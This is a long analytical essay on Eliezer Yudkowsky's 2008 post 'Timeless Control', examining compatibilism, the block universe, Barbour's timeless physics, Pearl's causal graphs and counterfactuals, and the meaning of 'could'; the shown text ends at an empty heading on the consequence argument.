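# Yudkowsky's "Timeless Control": choice and agency in a fixed universe

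## The question the essay answers, and the ideas it assumes

"Timeless Control" is a philosophical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, who posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 7 June 2008. It opens with a worry people have about free will: "If the future is determined by physics, how can anyone control it?" Yudkowsky answers that control is a relation of cause and effect between one part of history and a later part, such as a decision and its consequences. He argues that this relation still exists in a history entirely fixed by physics, so a fixed history does not rule out control.

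Philosophers would class the essay's position as compatibilism, the centuries-old view that free will and determinism can both be true. Yudkowsky's argument for it is distinctive because it draws on the physics of time and the mathematics of causation.

The essay came near the end of a long series of posts on quantum mechanics that began on 9 April 2008. In most of them Yudkowsky defended the many-worlds interpretation, a deterministic theory in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. In late May he turned to the physicist Julian Barbour's proposal that fundamental physics needs no time variable, and readers asked what that left for anyone to decide. He replied with "Thou Art Physics" on 6 June and "Timeless Control" on 7 June. Three more posts on free will followed. In "Causality and Moral Responsibility" (13 June) he holds that Lenin would still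 be to blame for what he did even if an alien had manufactured him. "Possibility and Could-ness" (14 June) analyzes the word "could", and "The Ultimate Source" (15 June) attacks the demand that free people be the original source of their own decisions.

Yudkowsky's guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (11 June 2008), arranges the posts by topic rather than date. "Timeless Control" is the last of eight posts under the heading "Timeless Physics", where he says the series moves from standard physics into "more speculative realms". Of those eight, only "Thou Art Physics" appears in *Quantum Physics and Many Worlds*, a part of the 2015 selection of his posts, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It is the thirteenth of fourteen essays in that part. "Timeless Control" stayed on the reading list in the LessWrong Wiki's *Free will (solution)*, between "Thou Art Physics" and "Possibility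 and Could-ness".

### Determinism, the block universe and Barbour

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Suppose someone drops a glass of water at 7:00:00 and a second later there is water on the floor. If determinism is true, the state of the world at 6:30 fixes that there will be water on the floor at 7:00:01. The state of the world at 7:00:01 equally fixes that someone dropped the glass at 7:00:00. The puddle did not cause the drop, so "fixes" does not mean "causes". Determinism also differs from predictability. In many-worlds physics the whole is determined, yet an experimenter cannot predict which result she will see, because different versions of her see different ones.

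The block universe is a picture of time in which the universe is one four-dimensional whole. A falling glass and the wet floor both exist, at different points along the time axis, and no moment is specially "now". The usual reason for believing this comes from special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. Two observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening at the same time. At low speeds the disagreement is about vx/c², where v is their relative speed, x the distance to the event and c the speed of light. This is negligible across a kitchen, but for the Andromeda galaxy, some 2.5 million light-years away, it comes to about four days between a person standing still and another strolling past in Andromeda's direction. If only the present were real, these two would need different lists of what is real in Andromeda, and relativity provides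 no reason to prefer either list. People who accept this argument conclude that all events are equally real.

Yudkowsky says only that relativity is "widely believed to suggest" the block universe, and he is right to be cautious, because a believer in a moving present can posit a privileged "now" that no instrument detects. One commenter under the essay argued roughly this, suggesting that absolute time may simply not have been detected yet. The block universe is also independent of determinism. It could contain a purely random event, which would have a place in the block even though nothing earlier determined it.

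Barbour goes further and removes the time axis. In standard quantum mechanics, a wavefunction, written ψ(r, t), assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement r of the particles at every time t. If r is the arrangement of all the particles in the universe, it already includes every clock, from wristwatches to the positions of the planets and the memories in people's brains. Yudkowsky's retelling, *Timeless Physics* (27 May 2008), points out that no arrangement ever repeats, because the universe keeps expanding. Each r therefore goes with a single t, so t adds no information to r. Removing t leaves ψ(r), a pattern over arrangements that never changes because there is no time for it to change in. Barbour's *The End of Time* (1999) calls the arrangements "Nows"; in a universe of three particles, each Now is a triangle. He attributes the impression of a past to "time capsules", Nows that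 contain mutually consistent records such as fossils and memories. His candidate for the governing law is the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, which physicists found when they tried to apply quantum theory to general relativity, and which has no time variable. All this was conjecture in 2008 and still is. Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of his post that the idea is unproven and not standard physics, and Barbour had said in 1999 that he could not yet see a direct experimental test.

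Little in "Timeless Control" depends on Barbour's timeless physics, since plain determinism raises the same question. Barbour's full picture may even be a problem for the essay. The philosophers Sam Baron, Peter Evans and Kristie Miller (2010), in *From Timeless Physical Theory to Timelessness*, separate two theories that Barbour calls timeless. In his version of general relativity, the Nows fall into a definite order, and one can reconstruct a measure of time from the differences between neighbouring Nows. They find "timeless" a dubious label for this theory. In his quantum theory, each Now has a fixed probability and no path through the Nows counts as the history of the world, and they think the label is warranted. Yudkowsky needs something closer to the first theory, because dropping the glass has to cause a particular spill. He had argued nine days earlier, in "Timeless Causality", that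 causal relations can exist without a time variable. His post on Barbour also includes his own argument that nobody has ever seen a single moment change, which he recalled devising alongside the decision theory he later published as *Timeless Decision Theory*.

### Causal graphs and surgery

The other technical idea the essay borrows is the causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop it. The glass example can be graphed if we suppose that someone's elbow struck the table. The jolt (J) made the hand let go of the glass (D) and rattled a spoon (R), and the drop spilled the water (S). The arrows run from J to D, J to R and D to S. If 1 means "happened" and 0 means "did not happen", the rules are D = J, R = J and S = D. On the morning in question, all four variables equal 1.

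To compute what would have happened if the glass had not dropped, one sets D to 0 by hand, deletes the rule D = J (which cuts the arrow into D), leaves J as it was, and recalculates everything downstream of D. The result is S = 0 and R = 1, so the water stays in the glass but the spoon still rattles. Yudkowsky calls this operation surgery. It differs from ordinary inference. Someone who merely learned, on some other morning, that the glass had stayed in the hand would conclude that there had been no jolt and therefore no rattle. After surgery, one can't infer J from D in this way, because the rule linking them has been deleted.

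The surgery is a calculation on a diagram, not a change to the world. If the diagram has the wrong arrows, the calculation gives the wrong answer. Yudkowsky thinks the puzzle about physics and control comes from drawing the arrows wrong.

### "Thou Art Physics"

He reached that diagnosis using a method he had set out in March 2008, in *Dissolving the Question*. Readers were to ask what goes on inside a mind that finds free will puzzling, instead of arguing about whether people have it or whether the concept makes sense. His model was the riddle of the tree that falls in an empty forest. Two people can agree that there were sound waves and that nobody heard anything, and still feel that they haven't settled whether the tree made a *sound*. Yudkowsky traces this to the way a mind might store a category, as a network with one central unit linked to units for the features. Even after every feature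 has a known value, the central unit has none, and this feels like an open question about the world. He set the same exercise for free will as homework. He wanted a "stack trace", a programmer's term for the list of nested steps that a program was carrying out when something went wrong. A story about how belief in free will helped hunter-gatherers reproduce would not be enough, because it gives a reason for the illusion to exist but does not explain how it works.

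The test of success is that no feeling of confusion remains. Yudkowsky concedes that people can feel they have finished when they haven't. LessWrong Wiki's *Free will* less cautiously describes the question as "fully and completely dissolved". Also, explaining how a mind comes to hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. If freedom and determinism really did conflict, some mental process would still lead people to think so. The diagnosis therefore also needs an argument that a correct picture contains no conflict between them.

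In the earlier essay *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky suggests that people who hear that physics fixes the future picture a causal graph with two arrows into "Future", one from "Me" and one from "Physics". If "Physics" alone determines "Future", then setting "Me" to a different decision changes nothing downstream, and choices make no difference. Hardly anyone would assert this graph outright, but he thinks it makes certain arguments sound reasonable in the background. His examples are a press release announcing that a brain scan has shown that your brain chooses and you do not, and the complaint that, if reductionism is true, nobody ever reasons from evidence because it was all quarks moving about. He cites no psychological experiment, so the graph remains a plausible guess about what people have in mind.

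Yudkowsky's correction is to put "Me" inside "Physics". When a hand picks up a glass, it is silly to ask whether the hand did it or the fingers, thumb and palm did. A person is related to their atoms in the same way. This is harder to accept because we can see fingers forming a hand but can't picture atoms forming a person. As a halfway step, Yudkowsky considers the claim that your desires, plans and actions determine the future and you do not. This is obviously mistaken, since your desires and plans are parts of you. He holds that these parts are in turn made of smaller parts, all the way down to physics, through levels that only science can uncover.

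The argument does not depend on minds being brains. Yudkowsky says that if a mind were something else, it would still be something that works in some way. When a commenter described free will as something that sits outside the system and makes free decisions, Yudkowsky answered that one could then define a "Grand System" that includes both the free thing and the rest, and ask the same question about that system.

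This argument answers the worry that a person's atoms control what happens in place of the person. It does less to show what is special about choosing, since a domino in a falling row is also part of physics and also causes the next one to fall. Yudkowsky replies that the physics of a person includes weighing options, judging their outcomes and being tempted. Incompatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism cannot both be true, will answer that these processes are as determined as the domino's fall, and that their complexity does not make a person free.

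He then goes a step past compatibilism. He argues that choice, control and moral responsibility, on any sensible reading, *require* determinism, or "at least some patches of determinism within the universe", and he proposes to call this view "Requiredism". As he puts it, "If it were not determined by physics, it could not be determined by you." For someone to carry a glass to the table on purpose, the wish has to shape the plan, the plan has to move the muscles, and the muscles have to move the glass. If one of these links breaks, the glass may still reach the table, but not because anyone chose to put it there.

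The idea is not new, though its name is. A commenter pointed out that most compatibilists have thought free will needs determinism, and that Hume had already stated the argument clearly in the eighteenth century. The commenter added that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls it the "Mind argument", after the journal *Mind*, which printed several versions of it in the twentieth century.

Yudkowsky's step from "undetermined" to "chaotic" is doubtful. He contrasts a lawful world with "utter chaos", and a commenter under *Timeless Control* objected that "completely determined or completely random" is a false dichotomy. Suppose a woman stands outside a burning house. Her pity and fear give a 90 percent chance that she runs in and a 10 percent chance that she holds back, and nothing in the world settles which. This isn't chaos, because the odds depend on her reasons and would shift if the reasons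 did, and once she decides, she acts accordingly. Exact laws of chance would provide enough order. Yudkowsky concedes some of this by requiring only "patches" of determinism, which leaves room for some undetermined events. But libertarians, meaning philosophers who believe in free will and deny determinism, usually want the undetermined event at the moment of decision, where Requiredism most needs a patch of determinism.

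Another commenter replied that someone who settled every decision by tossing a coin would be undetermined but would have no free will, because the coin toss would control what they did. This is a strong objection to the libertarian view. If two women have the same reasons and only one of them runs in, nothing about either explains the difference, and it is hard to see why the difference should count as hers. But the reply shows only that chance adds no control, not that chance destroys it. The woman who has a 90 percent chance of running in still does so out of pity when she runs in. Requiredism, taken literally, is therefore too strong. Control requires a dependable connection from reasons to decision and from decision to result, and determinism is the strictest way of providing one. "Timeless Control" needs only this weaker claim, because it argues against the belief that a fixed future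 leaves the decision with no role in what happens.

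## Why the future is not "already" fixed, and what it means to change it

Yudkowsky argues that even if physics fixes what you will do at noon, the matter is not "already" settled at breakfast, so thinking it over is not a waste of time. He calls "already" a timeful word, like "before" and "always", because it relates one event to another within time. The block universe is the whole of time, so it did not itself come before or after anything, and it has not lasted for either ages or a second. According to *Timeless Control*, people who picture it as a great motionless object are adding a time outside it, because their own thoughts continue while the imagined object stays still. In the block, a lamp's being on at 7:02 is located at 7:02 and does not exist at 6:00.

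Yudkowsky suspects that people who forget this imagine a "Determinator". At 6:00 am, which stands for the dawn of time, the Determinator writes down what you will decide at 7:00 about switching on a lamp. Separately, it writes down whether the lamp will be on at 7:02. Your decision would be useless in such a world, because the entry for 7:02 would have been the same if you had decided the other way. A causal graph of this world has arrows from "Determinism" to the choice and to the outcome, but none from the choice to the outcome. In deterministic physics, by contrast, the lamp comes on because a hand pressed a switch, and the hand moved because someone decided to move it.

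The decision is useless because the outcome doesn't depend on it, not because the outcome was fixed early. Suppose the Determinator wrote down only the state of the world at 6:00 and the laws of nature, and everything else followed from those. The outcome would be just as fixed, but it would now result from the decision, and a different decision would have led to a different outcome.

Yudkowsky's point about time words doesn't apply to one sense of "already." If determinism is true, the state of the world at 6:30, given the laws, permits only one 7:30. That is a fact about 6:30, and someone who reports it by saying "it was already settled at 6:30" is not confusing time with the view from outside it. Yudkowsky agrees that it is "exactly correct" that the state at 6:30 determined the whole future. He can rule out only that the outcome *existed* at 6:30. To show that the decision matters, he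 also needs the claim that the past fixes the outcome through the decision.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers argued over nearly the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* describes a version from Cicero's *On Fate*. According to this argument, if it has always been true that you will recover from your illness, you will recover no matter what you do, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero reports that the Greeks called this the idle argument. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) explains that anyone persuaded by it might lead a life of inaction.

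The standard answer comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. The Stoics believed in something close to a real Determinator, a god who arranged the chain of causes at the beginning of the world so that everything would turn out as well as it could. Chrysippus saw that such a god need not fix each outcome separately. Some outcomes are "simple", such as the death of a mortal, which will happen whatever they do. Others are "conjoined" with the events that bring them about. Oedipus can't be fated to be born to Laius unless Laius is also fated to sleep with Jocasta, and nobody can be fated to wrestle whether or not they have an opponent. In the same way, a recovery and a call to the doctor can be "co-fated". A man can then be fated to recover even though he would die if he did not call the doctor.

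This is essentially Yudkowsky's answer about the lamp, and Chrysippus reached it without relying on a block universe or relativity. It works in any world where outcomes depend on actions, but it shows only that acting has a point, not that anyone could have acted otherwise. The Stoics accepted this limit. They held that seeking treatment is in the patient's power, but denied that the patient is free to choose whether to seek it.

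A commenter under *Timeless Control* made a related complaint, that incompatibilists never claimed you could remove the choice from history and leave everything else unchanged. This is fair with regard to philosophers. Those who use the best-known incompatibilist argument, the consequence argument, can accept that outcomes depend on choices. They object that the choices follow from a distant past and laws of nature that nobody controls. Yudkowsky was writing about a confusion he thought his readers had, and the evidence on how common it is looks mixed. *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) reports five studies in which people distinguished determinism from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever we do. In May 2025 the researcher Sam Murray, replying to the blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, wrote that he and two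 colleagues had found people's answers about determinism inconsistent. Perhaps people can draw the distinction when researchers ask them to but don't keep it in mind.

### Why a single moment cannot change

Someone who accepts all this might still ask how they can control the future without changing it. Yudkowsky replies that change is a comparison between two times. Let L(t) be the state of a lamp at time t, and suppose someone switches the lamp on at 7:01. Then L(7:00) = off and L(7:02) = on, so the lamp has changed between 7:00 and 7:02. But *the lamp at 7:02* can't change, because L(7:02) has only one value.

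For a moment to change, it would need a second kind of time to change in, which Yudkowsky calls meta-time. The state of the lamp would then depend on two numbers, the time and the meta-time:

L(7:02, 3:00) = off and L(7:02, 3:01) = on.

But L(7:02, 3:00) is again a single value, and nobody has seen *that* change. Changing it would require a meta-meta-time, and the same problem would come up again, because a point with all its coordinates filled in has one state, however many time dimensions we add. Yudkowsky concludes that if control meant changing a single moment, nobody could have any, whether or not physics was deterministic. He therefore says that we *determine* what happens at a future moment and do not change it. The decision to flip the switch makes L(7:02) equal "on", and L(7:02) never had another value.

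When Yudkowsky first set out the lamp example, in *Timeless Physics*, he wrote that he had no idea whether the argument was new. Most of it was already in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, where the philosopher David Lewis (1976) used it to explain why a time traveller cannot change the past. For Lewis, change is a difference between successive parts of a lasting thing, much as the scenery "changes" between the east and the west of a landscape. The events of a single moment have no successive parts, so they can't change, any more than a number can. He adds that nobody can change a present or future moment either. But people can make the future different from how it would have been without them, which is a difference between the actual future and one that was never actual.

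Bernstein's *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future* describes the view that no one can change the past as part of the default view among philosophers today. Lewis relied on ordinary four-dimensional spacetime and nothing like Barbour's physics. That answers a commenter under *Timeless Physics* who asked Yudkowsky whether he needed Barbour or whether the standard block universe would do. The standard block universe is more than enough for the lamp argument.

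One reader of the series found the argument baffling because nobody they had talked to believed that a future moment could first contain one thing and then another. The view is rare, but some philosophers have defended it. Andreoletti and Spolaore (2021), in *The future ain’t what it used to be*, call it mutable futurism and trace it to a 1977 sketch by Peter Geach and later papers by Patrick Todd. In their example, a hiker named Anne notices a stone rolling towards a cliff. She hesitates, then lunges and catches it, and only afterwards sees that a man named Bob was standing below. A mutable futurist holds that a certain later moment really did contain the stone hitting Bob while Anne hesitated, but no longer did once she acted.

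Andreoletti and Spolaore, who don't hold mutable futurism themselves, show that the view is contradictory if time has one dimension and no moment is objectively present. They then make it consistent by adding a moving present and a second time dimension, "hyper-time", which is the same as Yudkowsky's meta-time. His regress does not refute this version outright. A mutable futurist wants a future moment to differ between two hyper-times. She doesn't need it to change at a single hyper-time, just as someone who switches on a lamp doesn't need the lamp's state at 7:02 to change.

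The mutable futurist still has to show that a difference across hyper-time is a real change in the future, and not just another fixed pattern in a bigger block. Andreoletti and Spolaore raise this objection in a footnote, where they grant that the whole two-dimensional set of events is permanent from a God's-eye view, and they leave the matter open. The lamp argument is therefore safest against people who think there is one time dimension, with one set of events at each moment. Most people think this, and against them the argument doesn't depend on determinism or timeless physics.

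### What does change when someone acts

Even so, it often feels as though the future changes. *Timeless Physics* gives the example of a credit card bill. At 1:00 pm you discover that the bill is due tomorrow and that the automatic payment has not gone through, so you expect to pay interest. You pay the bill online, and at 1:02 pm you no longer expect any interest. Yudkowsky comments that your *imagination* of the future changed. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose you had misread the page, and at 1:02 you noticed that the bill had been paid last week. Your expectation would have changed in the same way, but you would not have controlled anything.

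*Timeless Control* has a better account. Suppose a rock is rolling down a hill. From the state of the rock and the hill at a given moment, one can calculate that the rock would reach the bottom if nothing outside acted on them. Yudkowsky calls this calculated outcome the future-in-isolation of that part of the world. If you reach in and stop the rock, its future-in-isolation is now to stay where it is. If someone later tips it over, its future-in-isolation is again to reach the bottom. Each of these outcomes is calculated from the state of the hill at a particular time, so the future-in-isolation can change over time in the ordinary sense. With the bill, the future-in-isolation of your account calculated at 1:00 includes interest, and the one calculated at 1:02 doesn't. If you had merely misread the page, neither would have included interest. What actually happens tomorrow stays the same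 throughout, and your payment helps determine it.

This also weakens one of the main reasons for believing in a mutable future. Geach argued that to prevent something is to stop what *was going to happen*, and that defining this as what would have happened unless someone prevented it is circular. The future-in-isolation avoids the circularity because we calculate it by leaving out all outside influences, without mentioning prevention. If we leave Anne out of the calculation, then while she hesitated, the stone was going to hit Bob, and after she caught it, the stone was no longer going to hit him. This change doesn't require any later moment to lose an event it once contained. Todd would probably resist this account, since he has considered and rejected an analysis of prevention in terms of what would have happened otherwise.

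A weakness of this account is that whether Anne changed the future depends on where we draw the boundary. If the world is deterministic and the boundary is wide enough to include Anne and everything that affects her, the future-in-isolation contained the catch all along. A commenter also asked what "isolated" could mean here, since if we ignore everything outside the hill, there is no planet to pull the rock down and it won't roll. Yudkowsky replied that we would include the pull of gravity without modelling the Earth. That is sensible, but it means that some outside influences count as background and others as interference, and physics doesn't determine which are which.

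Yudkowsky admits that the hill is not really isolated and that we can only imagine the future it would have if it were. But the boundary around the hill is not arbitrary for someone deciding whether to stop the rock. They have to leave their own decision out of the calculation because they haven't made it yet.

Yudkowsky's Grand System includes everything, both physics and any free will that acts on it, so nothing outside it can change its future. He concludes that even a will acting on physics from outside could not change what happens, because the future would be "fully determined" by the two together. Adding an even freer will outside that system would only produce a larger system.

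By definition, nothing acts on everything from outside, but this does not make everything deterministic. A larger system that included a free will would have one actual future. Determinism also requires laws that fix that future from earlier states, and if the will's choices were undetermined before, counting it as part of the system does not make it obey such laws. Someone who believes in such a will has to give up the hope of changing what happens, but they can still believe that its choices are undetermined, which may be all they wanted.

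### The burning orphanage

Yudkowsky's last argument starts by supposing, as his opponents do, that the future doesn't exist yet and that free choices can change it, although he wonders in passing how both could be true. In his example, you freely choose at 6:30 to rescue three toddlers from a burning orphanage, so at 7:00 they are alive and happy instead of dead. At 7:30 somebody tells you that the past is fixed, so you can no longer have chosen differently and the outcome can no longer be any different. They conclude that your choice at 6:30 is no longer free and that you deserve no credit for it.

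A choice clearly does not stop being free because time has passed. In the block universe, whether a choice is in the past or the future depends only on where in the block one is looking from. Yudkowsky therefore asks why a future choice can't be both fixed and free if a past choice can.

This is the step that relies on the block universe, so people who reject the block can refuse the comparison. One commenter wrote that in ordinary time the past no longer exists, so there is no question of its changing, and that talk of changing the future is about what is likely to happen in a future that doesn't exist yet. The comment fits presentism, the theory that only the present exists. But presentism is an odd basis for refusing the comparison, because it puts the past and the future on the same footing. The growing block theory is a better basis. According to it, the past and the present exist and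 the future does not, so reality grows as new moments are added. On that theory, yesterday's rescue really does differ from tomorrow's, because only yesterday's is part of reality.

This difference doesn't make anyone free, however. Suppose that reality is a growing block and that determinism is true. Tomorrow's rescue does not exist yet, but the present state of the world and the laws allow only one tomorrow. Anyone who worried about determinism should be just as worried as before. To make the future open in the way they want, they would also have to deny determinism. But someone who denies determinism can accept an ordinary block universe, which does not require it, so whether the future exists matters much less to freedom than it first appears.

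The orphanage argument has a weakness that doesn't depend on any theory of time. Carneades, who led the sceptical Academy in Athens in the second century BC, had compared the past and the future much as Yudkowsky does. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he held that a statement about the past is true simply because the thing happened, and a statement about the future is true simply because the thing will happen. If you are going to rescue the toddlers tomorrow, it is true today that you will, but this truth doesn't make you do it. Your doing it is what makes the statement true. Yet Carneades also held that causal determinism *would* take our actions out of our power, because a chain of earlier causes would leave us unable to make things turn out otherwise. (O’Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, cautions that, as a sceptic, Carneades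 probably did not endorse the positions he argued for.)

The same distinction applies to the orphanage. At 7:30 the rescue is fixed because it has happened, and it happened because you chose it. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before your birth also fixes it. The story shows that a choice can be free even though it is fixed once made. Incompatibilists can accept this and still deny that a choice is free if it was fixed by causes that predate the person who made it.

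## Whether choices cause anything, and whether they could have gone otherwise

Yudkowsky's account of control requires that decisions cause later events, not the reverse. In a timeless universe, nobody can define the cause as whichever event came first. "Timeless Causality" therefore tries to recover the direction of causation from statistics alone.

### Finding the direction of causes without a clock

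The test relies on a difference between sharing a cause and sharing an effect. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, L, and two people in separate rooms each write down how it landed. Each gets it right with probability 0.9, and their mistakes are unrelated. Call their notes M1 and M2. A machine, R, then records whether the notes differ.

If you know that the coin landed heads, the chance that the second note reads "heads" is 0.9. It is still 0.9 after you read the first note, because the first note could tell you about the second only by telling you about the coin. The coin screens off the notes from each other:

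P(M2 | L) = P(M2 | M1, L).

Now suppose you know only that the notes differ. The chance that the second reads "heads" is 0.5. If you then read the first note and it reads "tails", the chance rises to 1. So

P(M2 | R) ≠ P(M2 | M1, R).

You could work out from a long record of such trials that influence runs from L to R, even without being told which came first. If R had caused the notes and the notes had caused L, you would instead expect the notes to be independent given R and related given L.

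Yudkowsky admits that this trick needs an element of chance. It fails in the deterministic physics he favours, where each state of the world allows exactly one next state and exactly one previous state, so he falls back on a less formal argument. If humanity sent colonists to distant parts of the universe and cosmic expansion then separated them forever, the colonies would still resemble each other because they share a past. But we would be astonished to meet English-speaking humans from a second Earth that had never shared a past with ours. He concedes that using words like "surprising" reintroduces probability.

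The test can still work under determinism if the probabilities come from details that the graph leaves out, and if those details are unrelated between the two rooms at the start. For example, whether a writer gets the coin right may depend on the lighting and on how tired they are, and physics may determine all of that. If we played the same history backwards, the details in the two rooms would have to match up without anyone having arranged it. The direction of causation therefore depends on how the world started as well as on its laws.

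One commenter tried to construct a counterexample to the test. Someone buys the two heaviest windows of equal mass that the money in two bank accounts will pay for. Vandals smash both, and some of the glass falls inside the house and the rest outside. You can't work out a window's mass from the bank balances alone, because you also need the price of glass, so you would still learn the mass of one window by weighing the other. You can work it out from the broken glass, since each window weighed half the total. By the test, the broken glass caused the windows, and the windows caused the bank balances.

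Another commenter called this cheating, because M1 always equals M2 and the test assumes that the past produces each of them separately. The first commenter asked what justified assuming that the universe works that way. Adding the price of glass to the list of causes stops the test from giving the wrong answer, but it then gives no answer at all, because the balances and the price together determine both masses and weighing one window adds no information in either direction. The test is useful when we have listed the relevant causes and left some chance in the system, but it can't define causation for every case.

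A commenter also quoted a passage from Pearl's book *Causality* suggesting that the agreement between the direction of time and the direction we infer from statistics is "a byproduct of the human choice of linguistic primitives", not a feature of physical reality. Pearl and a colleague had speculated that evolution favoured descriptions suited to predicting the future over ones suited to explaining the present. Yudkowsky had relied on a different essay, in which Pearl treats causal arrows as more fundamental than the correlations they produce. Even if both of Pearl's views are right, Yudkowsky can't simply cite him to show that causation has a physical direction.

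Even so, the approach has admirers. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant calling the "Pearlian Theory of Time" the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. The post says its author had seen the view explained explicitly only in "Timeless Causality" and "Timeless Physics".

### Where the direction comes from

Several commenters thought that the direction comes from entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which was very low in the early universe and has risen since. Yudkowsky knew this standard view but resisted it. He argued that computing a universe that *ends* in low entropy would require simulating a vast number of universes and discarding nearly all of them, whereas a universe that starts in low entropy can be computed step by step. But this contrast already depends on a special condition at one end of history,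 which is the standard explanation of the direction.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, explains how entropy could give causation a direction. The basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so on their own they make it more likely that a footprint on a beach formed by chance from smoother sand than that a foot made it. If we add that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, the footprint is almost certainly what remains of a sharper one, and so a record of a foot. Together, that starting condition and the beach's present state settle the large-scale past wherever it has left records, so changing something on the beach now makes no difference to the probability that someone walked there yesterday. No matching condition holds at the end of time, so a change now does make a difference to tomorrow.

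This works only if we describe the world in terms of footprints and not individual particles. The direction is still not just a product of human perception, because the pattern this coarse description picks out is real. Ismael calls Pearl's view incomplete for a related reason. She compares agents to the turbines in a dam, which turn with the current because people built them to exploit it. Creatures that gather information and act on it use energy, so they too depend on rising entropy. They evolved to exploit the records and regularities that come with it.

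Recent work on physics largely agrees. *Causality in Physics* (2026) treats causality as emerging from time-symmetric laws, a low-entropy past and a coarse description. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) calls it widely accepted that the time asymmetries we observe come from a distant low-entropy condition and not from fundamental theory.

The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam disagrees in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical* (2023). Entropy is overwhelmingly likely to rise but not certain to, so if nothing else protected the past, there would be some small chance of influencing it. Someone could then feed the result of a forward process into a backward one and use the output to alter the original input, giving one quantity two values at the same place and time. Adlam concludes that the possible processes must fit together in a way that rules out such loops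 entirely. She sets aside branching universes, so her argument doesn't carry over directly to the many-worlds physics that Yudkowsky defends.

The argument of "Timeless Control" does not depend on which of these accounts is right. Ismael's account applies to objects as large as hands, switches and glasses, and on Adlam's account, too, our decisions influence the future. Whether a world with no time at all could contain causes is a harder question. Jonathan Tallant, in *Causation in a Timeless world?*, examines an argument by Baron and Miller that it could. They imagine two linked quantum particles in a timeless world. If one had not been spinning up, the other would not have been spinning down, and they count this dependence as causation. Tallant replies with the example of a red rod and a blue rod soldered end to end and spinning together. If the red half had a different speed, so would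 the blue half, but neither half's spin causes the other's. The dependence between the particles also runs equally in both directions, so it would not help explain control.

Tallant's own answer to whether there can be causation without time is "tentatively, yes". He imagines a series of frozen instants without relations of earlier and later, whose order again comes from entropy. He argues that what happens at one instant can still depend on what happens at another. If such dependence is enough for causation, there is causation without time, but he grants that someone could reject that theory of causation.

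### The two mistaken graphs

After discussing causes, *Timeless Control* returns to the worry that a fixed future makes choices pointless, and traces it to two wrong causal graphs. The first is the Determinator's graph, in which "Determinism" causes both the past and the future, with no direct link between them. In this graph, surgery on the glass makes no difference to the spill.

The second graph is more tempting. It has arrows from the past to both the present and the future, but none from the present to the future, so surgery on the present again changes nothing that comes later. People might arrive at this graph by reasoning that if one can calculate the future from the past alone, the present must have no effect on it.

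Yudkowsky objects that this graph breaks locality, the principle that physical influences pass through neighbouring points and don't skip over them. He also says that nobody can compute the future from the past without computing something that looks exactly like the present. This second objection is too strong as a general rule, because a physicist can work out where a falling rock will be after two seconds without first working out where it is after one. But only the calculation skips that step. The rock still has to pass through the points in between, so locality is enough to reject the graph.

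On the correct causal graph, the past causes the present and the present causes the future, so if we intervene to stop the glass from being dropped, the floor stays dry. "If I hadn't dropped the glass, the water wouldn't have spilled" is therefore true, even though the state of the world at 6:30 determined the spill. The claim about 6:30 describes the whole of history from outside, while the claim about the glass describes how one part of history depends on another.

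In a strictly deterministic world, statistics can't single out the correct graph, although Yudkowsky writes that "the statistics force you to draw" it. If the past fixes the present exactly and the present fixes the future exactly, then the future is a function of either one, and the mistaken graph fits every observation equally well. We can tell the two graphs apart because our graphs omit some details of the past. If people toss coins to decide whether to drop their glasses, the spills will correlate with the drops regardless of what else happened that morning.

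### Whether anyone can test a counterfactual

Yudkowsky calls counterfactuals, the statements this method produces, "untestable, unobservable", and says they are not facts unless we count them as mathematical properties of certain causal diagrams. If someone dropped a glass, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had held on to it.

One reply is that experiments routinely test such claims. An experimenter can drop fifty glasses, hold on to fifty others, and see which ones break. Ismael describes the theory of causation behind causal graphs as grounded in experimental practice. Adlam also ties counterfactuals to things people can repeat. She treats a process as a family of possible experiments, and on her view, saying that a device carries out a process means saying what it would have produced from other inputs.

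This reply works for general rules but not always for individual cases. Suppose half the patients who take a pill recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The pill may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A patient who took the pill and stayed ill would have recovered without it on the second theory but not on the first, and a trial that only counts recoveries can't distinguish the two theories. Yudkowsky is right about cases like this, but in the glass example we know the mechanism well enough that the doubt is negligible, so "untestable" is misleading.

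### What "could" means

We can use surgery to work out what would have happened if you had held on to the glass, but not whether you *could* have held on. In "Possibility and Could-ness", Yudkowsky explains "could" by describing a planning program. The program starts from a description of the present, lists the available actions, works out where each would lead, and repeats this for the new states. It marks every state it finds this way as reachable, and only then compares them and chooses.

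Suppose a woman outside the burning orphanage plans in this way. She marks "inside with the toddlers" and "still on the pavement" as reachable, but not "on the roof", because she has no ladder. She prefers the first and runs in. Afterwards she says she could have stayed on the pavement, meaning that this was within reach if she had chosen it. A deterministic program could do the same. It has to mark both options as reachable before it can choose between them, so choosing one doesn't show that it was wrong to mark the other as reachable.

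This is a good explanation of why options feel open to someone who is deliberating, but it needs two additions to tell us when someone really could have done something. First, the planner's map has to be right, because a locked door is not a way in even if she marked it as one. Second, she has to be able to choose the option. If a woman were so afraid of fire that she could never decide to run in, we wouldn't say that she could have saved anyone, even though she would have got inside if she had decided to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes compatibilist accounts that deal with this by excluding compulsion and requiring that people can weigh their reasons and sometimes change them.

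### The consequence argument

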